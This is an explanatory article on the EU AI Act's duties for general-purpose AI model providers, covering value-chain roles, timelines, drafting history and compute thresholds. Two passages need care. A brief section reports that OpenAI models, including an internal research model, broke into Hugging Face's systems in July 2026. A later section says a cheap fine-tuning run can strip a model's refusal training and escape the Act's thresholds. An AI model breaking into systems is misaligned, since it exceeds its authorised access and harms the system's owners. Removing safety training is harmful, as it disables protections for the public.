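# Obligations on foundation model providers under the EU AI Act

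## The AI Act and the companies it regulates

The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have been taking effect in stages since. Its stated aims include a working single market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act covers organisations that sell or use AI products in the EU, and the companies that supply the models inside those products. A supplier based in California or Hangzhou is covered once it puts a model on the EU market.

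A law of this kind is hard to apply to model providers because they cannot know every use of their models. A lift manufacturer knows that its product will carry people up and down a building, and can test it for that. But one customer may use a large language model to translate menus and another to sort job applications, and the company that trained it may never hear of either. In outline, the Act requires providers to record and pass on facts about the model itself, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models. Most of the duties that depend on a particular use fall on the companies closer to that use.

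The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use for which a provider intends an AI system, but it has no equivalent term for models.

### Models and systems

The Act treats ChatGPT, an AI system, as separate from the model behind it, although people usually talk about them as one thing. A model is roughly what training produces, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a design for computing with them. By itself it has no way to take a customer's question or show an answer. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system (the text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

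Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. The term "machine" includes processors, memory and networking units as well as code and operating systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

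The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" but not an "AI model". This gap is common. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. Most of the official wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose use of "model" has changed over time. In 2019 it meant a representation of the world around a system, but by 2024 a single OECD document used the word in five senses. This does little harm in a voluntary framework, and the OECD stated that it deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. Under the Act, however, legal duties depend on the distinction between models and systems.

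Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in what someone built around it, though neither arose under the AI Act. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application called AlienChat over obscene output. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model, because parts of the application had elicited the output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there, citing the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may well have remained in the model.

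The proposed fix is to define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything added to it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a company changes the system if it rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions, and the model if it retrains the parameters. The proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with recital 97 and works well enough in ordinary cases.

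### Three companies in a chain

A furniture shop might use a chat assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about late deliveries. One company trained the language model and sells access to it over the internet. A second company bought that access, added an interface and a connection to order records, and sells the shop a subscription to the resulting assistant.

The company that trained the model is the *model provider*, because it developed a general-purpose AI model, or had one developed, and put it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's definition also covers models supplied free of charge. The maker of the assistant is a *downstream provider*, because it supplies an AI system that integrates a model. The shop is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so the customer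 asking about the sofa has no duties. The *value chain* runs from the model provider to the people the system affects.

These roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold several. OpenAI is a model provider when it supplies GPT-5 to other businesses, and it is also an AI system provider because it offers ChatGPT. The definition of a downstream provider expressly includes companies that build on their own models. The Act also has rules for importers, distributors and the EU representatives that foreign providers appoint, but most of the obligations fall on the three main roles.

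In such a chain, the model provider knows how it trained and tested the model but knows nothing about the sofas. The shop, which knows its customers, cannot see the training data. The company in the middle has to use a component it did not build to make a product that complies with the law. Much of what the Act requires of model providers exists to get information to that company.

### Two sets of rules

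For AI systems, what counts is the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk.

The Act's top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

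High-risk AI systems rank below these, and a system can qualify in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes estimating a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The second way is through product law. An AI safety component in a medical device or a lift, for example, can be high-risk because the product already needs an outside safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, testing and human oversight, among others, and deployers have their own duties.

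Other uses are subject mainly to disclosure rules. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must be labelled. The sofa assistant falls into this group. Most other systems face few specific requirements, though providers and deployers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, softened that duty, so employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

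The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately, in Chapter V, and defines them by their capabilities. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how the provider puts it on the market, and can be built into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A model that only forecasts hurricanes would fall outside the chapter, however good it was, and the Act would apply to it only through the systems that contain it.

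Chapter V sets a higher tier for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the value chain. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. In practice, regulators use the amount of computation that went into training as a first indicator. Providers in this tier must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these rules address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

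If the company behind the sofa assistant adapts it to help a bank judge whether loan applicants are creditworthy, the system falls on the Annex III list. Once the rules for listed systems apply, the company and the bank will both have substantial obligations. The model provider's duties under Chapter V do not change, because the model is the same, and the model provider need not even know about the bank.

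What every model provider owes is in Article 53(1). The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page has four duties:

- (a) Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office and national authorities on request.
- (b) Give downstream providers the information that they need to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
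- (c) Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- (d) Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from duties (a) and (b) if they publish the parameters and certain information about the model, unless the model has systemic risk. Duty (b) connects the two sets of rules, since a downstream provider with a high-risk AI system can hardly document that system without knowing something about the model inside it. The Act deals with human oversight and nondiscrimination mainly in its requirements for high-risk AI systems, not in the four duties, so they bind the provider of a hiring tool far more directly than the provider of the underlying model.

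The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has sole responsibility for supervising compliance with Chapter V. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model provider, as well as systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

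### When the rules apply

The dates below follow the Act as it stood after the amendments of July 2026.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers under Chapter V |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; disclosure rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; end of the grace period for machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
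| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in the uses that Annex III lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products |

Model providers had legal duties for a year before anyone could fine them for a breach. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office spent that year in technical talks with the providers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It still prefers to start with talks, but it took formal action soon after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent model providers the first requests on 24 August 2026.

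The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last two dates in the table. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the listed high-risk uses would otherwise have applied six days later, on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2027. According to the recitals, the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Marcelin supports the second reason, reporting that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

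The Omnibus was the Act's first substantive amendment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading it as a general pause. The Omnibus changed none of the dates that apply to model providers.

The revised timetable changed the order in which companies in a chain must act, arguably for the better. Under the original timetable, a company selling a credit-scoring system built on an older model would have had to comply in August 2026, while the model's supplier had until August 2027 to produce its documentation. The supplier's deadline now comes four months before the system provider's. The rules are also stricter for older models than for older systems. Any general-purpose AI model that has been on the market since before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, whereas a high-risk AI system already on sale when its rules begin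 is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Some secondary sources still give 2026 and 2027 as the start dates for the high-risk rules. Even the first recital of the Omnibus gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the rules apply, because it describes the Act before amendment. It is safest to check any date against the consolidated text of Article 113 or a marked-up comparison of the old and new wording, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

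## What became of the general principles for foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to apply six general principles, including human oversight and nondiscrimination, to companies that make foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The Act that became law a year later mentions those principles only in a recital. Most model providers must document and disclose information about their models, but they need not meet a standard of fairness or human control. Commentary from 2023 often describes duties that never became law, so it helps to check which text an article discusses.

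### Three drafts

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, according to a timeline in Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The proposal regulated AI systems by their use and had no separate duties for companies that supply the models inside them. Recital 60 did say that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build on them.

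The Council, which represents national governments, approved its negotiating position in December 2022, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). The position covered "general purpose AI systems" and left the Commission to decide in a later act how the high-risk requirements would apply to them.

The principles trace back to ethics guidelines published in 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In an opinion, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (2022) proposed a recital based on those requirements, under which AI systems should respect a set of general principles.

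The full Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, voting 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Its amendments (European Parliament, 2024, P9_TA(2023)0236) put the principles in their own article and extended them to foundation models.

### Six principles and ten duties

Draft Article 4a told everyone the law covered to "make their best efforts to develop and use AI systems or foundation models" in line with six principles:

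- **Human agency and oversight:** AI serves people and respects their autonomy, and humans can appropriately control and oversee it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** AI causes as little unintended harm as possible and resists attempts to turn it to unlawful use.
- **Privacy and data governance:** AI complies with data protection rules and uses data of high quality.
- **Transparency:** People can trace and explain what an AI system does. They know when they are dealing with one, what it can and cannot do, and what rights they have.
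- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** Development includes diverse people and promotes equal access, while avoiding "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases" that EU or national law prohibits.
- **Social and environmental well-being:** AI is sustainable and benefits everyone, and its long-term effects on society and democracy are under watch.

Article 4a was fairly weak by itself. "Best efforts" is a soft standard, and the fifth principle covered only biases that were already illegal. The definitions mentioned only AI systems, although the opening sentence also covered foundation models. The article mostly referred companies to other articles. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems would comply with the principles by meeting the high-risk requirements, and foundation model providers would do so by meeting the requirements in Articles 28 to 28b. For AI systems in general,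 the principles would apply "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

Article 28b was much stronger. A provider had to meet the article's requirements before putting a foundation model on the market, whether it sold the model separately, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Seven duties applied to every provider, and three more to providers of generative AI.

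Most of the principles corresponded to one of these duties. For nondiscrimination, providers could use only datasets under proper data governance, with measures to examine "the suitability of the data sources and possible biases" and to reduce those biases. For transparency, they had to write "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use" for downstream providers, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. For robustness, they had to design and test their models for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and involve independent experts in the evaluation. For the environment, they had to reduce energy use and make it measurable, though this duty would not apply until technical standards existed.

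The broadest duty required providers to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any risks they could not remove. They also had to set up a quality management system and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

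Article 28b contained no separate duty of human oversight. The closest requirement was for appropriate "interpretability" and "corrigibility". Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct or stop a system. Even under Parliament's text, then, providers would have had to build models that people could oversee, but others would have been responsible for overseeing them. Recital 60g added that the duties in Article 28b "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

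### The Stanford grades

The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, graded ten providers against Parliament's draft. The four Stanford researchers counted 22 requirements and chose the 12 they could judge from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They scored each requirement from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider independently and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). All four then settled the final scores in discussion.

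No provider came close to 48. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36. Among better-known models, Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous scored lowest, with fewer than 10 points each, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Many providers scored 0 or 1 on copyrighted training data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their data. The draft also required providers to explain which risks they had failed to mitigate and why, and none of the ten did.

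Scores depended heavily on how a provider released its model. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, received 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources. PaLM 2, a closed model, received 11 of the 12 points for deployment, since a company that keeps control of its model can monitor how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues judged the requirements achievable, because a provider that matched the better of OpenAI and BigScience on each one would have scored 42.

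The grades measured disclosure more than conduct. A company that tested its model carefully and published nothing would have scored badly on testing. The researchers also had to leave out several of the most substantive requirements because outsiders could not assess them, so the full set would have been harder to meet than the scores suggest. They wrote their own rubrics because the draft did not specify precisely how to interpret its obligations. The grades do not establish whether a company complies today, because the text and the models have since changed.

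### Should the duties fall on the model or on its use?

Parliament wanted duties at both levels, and its recitals contain arguments for each.

The case for regulating foundation models begins with how widely companies can reuse them. Each model can be built into "countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems" (recital 60e), so a bias introduced in training can appear in the products of many companies, none of which can retrain the model. According to recital 60g, downstream providers' lack of control over the model's development creates a "power imbalance". A start-up that subscribes to a model, for example, can hardly make its supplier clean up the training data. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the companies bringing models to market should have more responsibility, and urged legislators to consider stronger deployment requirements for them. They also suggested public reporting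 on how people use the models, perhaps only for the most influential providers.

Recital 4 of the Commission's original proposal supported regulating uses by linking harm to "the circumstances regarding its specific application and use". Parliament kept those words but added "the level of technological development", which allowed for duties on models. But Parliament also wrote in recital 58a that deployers understand the use of a high-risk system better than anyone else. Deployers know whom a decision will affect, and they choose who checks it and who handles complaints. A model's tendency to respond slightly more warmly to some surnames might go unnoticed in a furniture shop's customer replies but could be unlawful in a tool that ranks job applicants.

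A legal duty to achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability is also hard to enforce if nobody agrees on how to measure them. According to Recital 60h, expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and methods for outside audits were still under development. The Stanford researchers had found the same gap when they looked for evaluation standards.

The argument for model-level duties seems strongest for defects that only the provider can find or repair, such as skewed training data. It is much weaker for human oversight because, when a bank uses a model to make loan decisions, the person who might overrule one works at the bank.

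### What the negotiators kept

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated through the second half of 2023. On 7 November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. According to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), "high-impact" models would also face adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Similarly, the final Act makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of model providers and sets a higher tier for models with systemic risk.

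Political agreement followed in December 2023. Representatives of the national governments endorsed the written text on 2 February 2024, Parliament approved it on 13 March, and the regulation is dated 13 June. The final text uses "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model" and omits the article on general principles.

The principles are now in recital 27, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which describes them as "non-binding". The recital follows the expert group's list of seven, so it includes accountability, which Parliament had left out. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but no one can fine a company for ignoring a recital.

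Companies can still adopt the principles by choice. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the AI Office and the member states must encourage codes of conduct for voluntarily applying the high-risk requirements to other AI systems. According to the Portuguese government page *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, these codes may also draw on the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Recital 165* extends the encouragement to AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is separate and also voluntary, but a model provider that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with binding duties.

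Of the general principles, transparency survived the negotiations best. Much of Parliament's reasoning about it remains in the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, which gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because so many systems may depend on their models. Parliament used this reasoning to support a long list of design, testing and data duties. The final recital calls for "proportionate transparency measures", which Article 53 sets out. Article 53 also requires providers to respect copyright and publish a summary of all training content, whereas Parliament's summary covered only copyrighted data. The legal paper *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* similarly describes the outcome as duties of transparency and intellectual property, and finds many contradictions in the text.

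Other parts of draft Article 28b were narrowed or dropped. The duty to assess and reduce risks now applies only to models with systemic risk. Article 53 requires no quality management system, no registration and no examination of training data for bias. Copyright and risk mitigation were among the four areas where the Stanford researchers found the lowest scores. Every model provider now has copyright obligations, but only providers of the most advanced models must mitigate risks.

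Oversight and nondiscrimination stayed in the requirements for high-risk AI systems, where the Commission had put them in 2021. Article 10 covers the data used to develop these systems, including possible biases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

### Who owes what under the final Act

In the table below, "binding" means the Act imposes a duty directly on that company, "indirect" means the company has some other duty that helps achieve the aim, and "absent" means the Act requires nothing of it.

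| | Model provider | Downstream provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Binding: documentation, information for downstream providers, training-content summary | Binding: instructions for high-risk systems; telling chatbot users that they are dealing with AI | Binding: telling workers and other affected people about high-risk systems; labelling deepfakes |
| **Human oversight, high-risk systems** | Indirect: information that the downstream provider needs | Binding: Article 14 | Binding: assigning competent, trained people with authority |
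| **Human oversight, other systems** | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Nondiscrimination, high-risk systems** | Indirect: information that the downstream provider needs | Binding: Article 10 | Indirect: representative input data, where the deployer controls it; for some deployers, an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights |
| **Nondiscrimination, other systems** | Absent, unless the bias amounts to a systemic risk | Absent | Absent |

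A company that builds a system on its own model has the duties in the first two columns. The table covers only the AI Act. An employer, for example, must also obey discrimination law, whatever software it uses.

Two articles of the Act impose indirect duties on model providers. Article 53 requires them to give downstream providers enough information to comply with the Act. Article 25 (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if their models are open source.

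Parliament had proposed such agreements in 2023. It had also proposed, in draft Article 28a, that a small company would not be bound by unfair terms imposed on it by a larger supplier. Article 25 does not include this protection. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, but these are voluntary, so a small downstream provider still depends a good deal on what its supplier will agree to.

The 2026 Omnibus delayed the table's duties for high-risk systems, including those in the transparency row, so they do not apply yet, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. No company in the chain has a duty under Article 10 or Article 14 until 2 December 2027.

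The Omnibus also added an Article 4a to the Act, which is a different provision from Parliament's draft Article 4a. The new article allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's reason, given in recital 9 of the Omnibus, is that harmful bias can arise in "other AI systems or models" as well as in high-risk systems. The article permits model providers to look for such bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so.

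## Who counts as the provider of a model

Only the provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties under Chapter V, so a company that trains, adapts or resells one first has to work out whether it is the provider. The Act's definitions contain no numerical thresholds, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a company asks whether the model is general-purpose, whether anyone has put it on the EU market, who did so, and whether someone else has since changed it enough to become the provider of a new model.

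The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them should expect to argue its case. The main figure was still the same on 30 July 2026, when Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described it as current. (That update gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission published them on 18 July 2025.)

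### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

The Commission uses training compute to judge whether a model is general-purpose, because it decided that it could not list every task such a model must perform. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, used to train the model. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

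The figure comes from recital 98, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. Compute combines model size and data in one number. For large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, a common approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model divides text into. Providers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either method is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

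The Commission checked the threshold against eight models of roughly a billion parameters, whose training had used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Whether a model crossed the threshold depended on both its size and the amount of training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens fell just below it, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens exceeded it. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

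The criterion has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech can use 10²⁴ FLOP in training and generate text, yet it is too narrow to count as general-purpose. A model below the threshold counts if it is unusually versatile. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a harder case because its training used 10²⁴ FLOP but proteins are not among the outputs in the criterion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place it in the Act's highest tier because of its capabilities.

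The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the main run that builds a model's general abilities) as a single model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. It explains in its AI Act FAQ that it chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good boundary between minor and major updates. A new release may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply if it descends from a model that was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

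### Is it on the EU market?

A provider puts a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. It can do this by offering access over the internet, uploading the model to a public repository or installing a copy on a customer's servers. A company that supplies its model only as part of its own chatbot or phone app has also put the model on the market.

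Under the guidelines, a company that uses its own model only internally still counts as a provider if it could not serve its customers without the model, or if the model's use affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model to vet loan applications would therefore be a provider.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that an AI company uses only for its own research. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Andrš raised the issue in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Pistillo had already set out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal models under the Act,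 and tested them against the Act's exceptions, in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission's FAQ describes internal use as covered "at least" in the two situations in the guidelines, which leaves room for it to cover others.

### Who put it there?

The definition of a model provider settles most cases. A company that pays another to train a model and then releases the model is the provider. When a developer uploads its model to a repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. An employer that buys licences for its staff is not a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

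Who counts as the provider can change when a model reaches the EU through another country. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Korean company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The model is then on the EU market and the American developer is its provider, although it has never dealt with anyone in Europe.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover both the model and any systems built on it for the EU. If the Korean company sells the app in France anyway, it becomes the model provider itself and would have to document and publicly summarise training that it did not carry out. A company planning to sell in the EU should therefore check whether a model's licence excludes the EU before building on it.

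A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy, and cooperates with the AI Office. Representatives can also submit notifications and incident reports for the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative, reports that the AI Office's first requests for information showed it expected providers to have appointed one already.

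### Has someone else changed it enough?

Many companies fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own examples. Under Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify how much change is enough. The Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute.

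If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table applies these rules to a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and without systemic risk.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
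|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold, original compute unknown | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A fine-tuning run | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuning run would need 5,000 times as much compute to make the modifier a provider. Even under the fallback threshold, it would need about 79 times as many tokens.

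In this example, the fallback threshold is 1/63 of the ordinary one, so a modifier gains nothing by not knowing the original model's training compute. A modifier can estimate that compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, so a provider that publishes both can spare its customers the fallback.

The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore catch modifiers of large models sooner. When a modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out of the calculation, so the modifier exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did.

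A modifier that becomes a provider has obligations only for its own changes. Its documentation describes the modification, and its copyright policy and training-content summary deal with the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative. The limit to its own changes does not apply if it modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties of that tier.

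None of this applies when the original provider makes the changes or has someone make them on its behalf. Fine-tuning through a provider's online service can make it unclear who is modifying the model, because the customer supplies the examples while the provider keeps the model. In such cases, the Commission may look at who controls the parameters. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modifier can separately become the provider of a high-risk AI *system*.

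### Open-source models

The open-source exemption covers the two documentation duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint an authorised representative. The Commission reads its conditions fairly strictly, and a model that anyone can download may still not meet them.

The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. It can require them to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also include proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public. But the exemption is lost if the licence:

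- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids people to pass the model on
- requires an extra licence once a product has a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The provider must also publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes money from it in certain indirect ways. It loses the exemption if it gives academics free access but charges businesses, or if users must buy a support contract to get access. The same applies if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for entry or shows paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access also ends the exemption, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. The provider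 may sell optional support or a premium version, provided that the model itself remains free and usable without them.

Only the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a training-content summary still apply. Authors cannot tell from a model's published parameters whether their books were in the training data, or whether the provider respected any opt-out.

Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Act excuses other open-source providers from documentation because openness already gives people much of the same information. With the most advanced models, regulators also want to know whether the provider has assessed and reduced the risk of serious harm, which published parameters do not show. According to recital 112, it may also be harder to make a model comply after an open-source release, and a provider cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

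### Does compute measure the right thing?

The one-third rule is a poor test of changes in behaviour because it assumes that a significant change to a model takes a lot of compute. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making weapons, and a short fine-tuning run on examples of harmful answers can undo that training. A run on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model, which is one ten-millionth of the threshold. A company that did this and published the resulting model would normally have no obligations under Chapter V. If the original model had the open-source exemption, nobody would have to produce technical documentation for either version.

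Compute is an imperfect guide to capabilities as well. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to match the most advanced models' capabilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or spending more compute each time the model runs. The Commission's counting rules also leave out the compute that went into a "parent" model when a developer trains a smaller model to imitate it. Regulators depend heavily on what providers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical way to check those figures or whether developers had used fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

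The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, but values it because even small companies can estimate it. In its Q&A on the guidelines, the Commission explains that it set the modification threshold high so that most businesses could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. That concern is reasonable, because under a much lower threshold the maker of the furniture shop's assistant might need a copyright policy and a public data summary just for fine-tuning a model on old customer emails. The Commission also expects that few modifications will exceed the threshold at present, and that more will as companies use more compute on them.

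The high threshold makes most sense for the copyright duties, since a small fine-tuning run adds little training data. It is harder to defend for models with systemic risk, where a modifier that became a provider would have to assess and reduce dangers. The Commission could arguably act against a dangerous modification that uses little compute, because one third is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the Q&A says companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, so a modifier below that level would have good reason to assume it is not a provider.

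Some researchers would measure capabilities directly. Sun and colleagues summarise a 2025 framework by Burden and colleagues that classifies a model as general-purpose according to four groups of abilities:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

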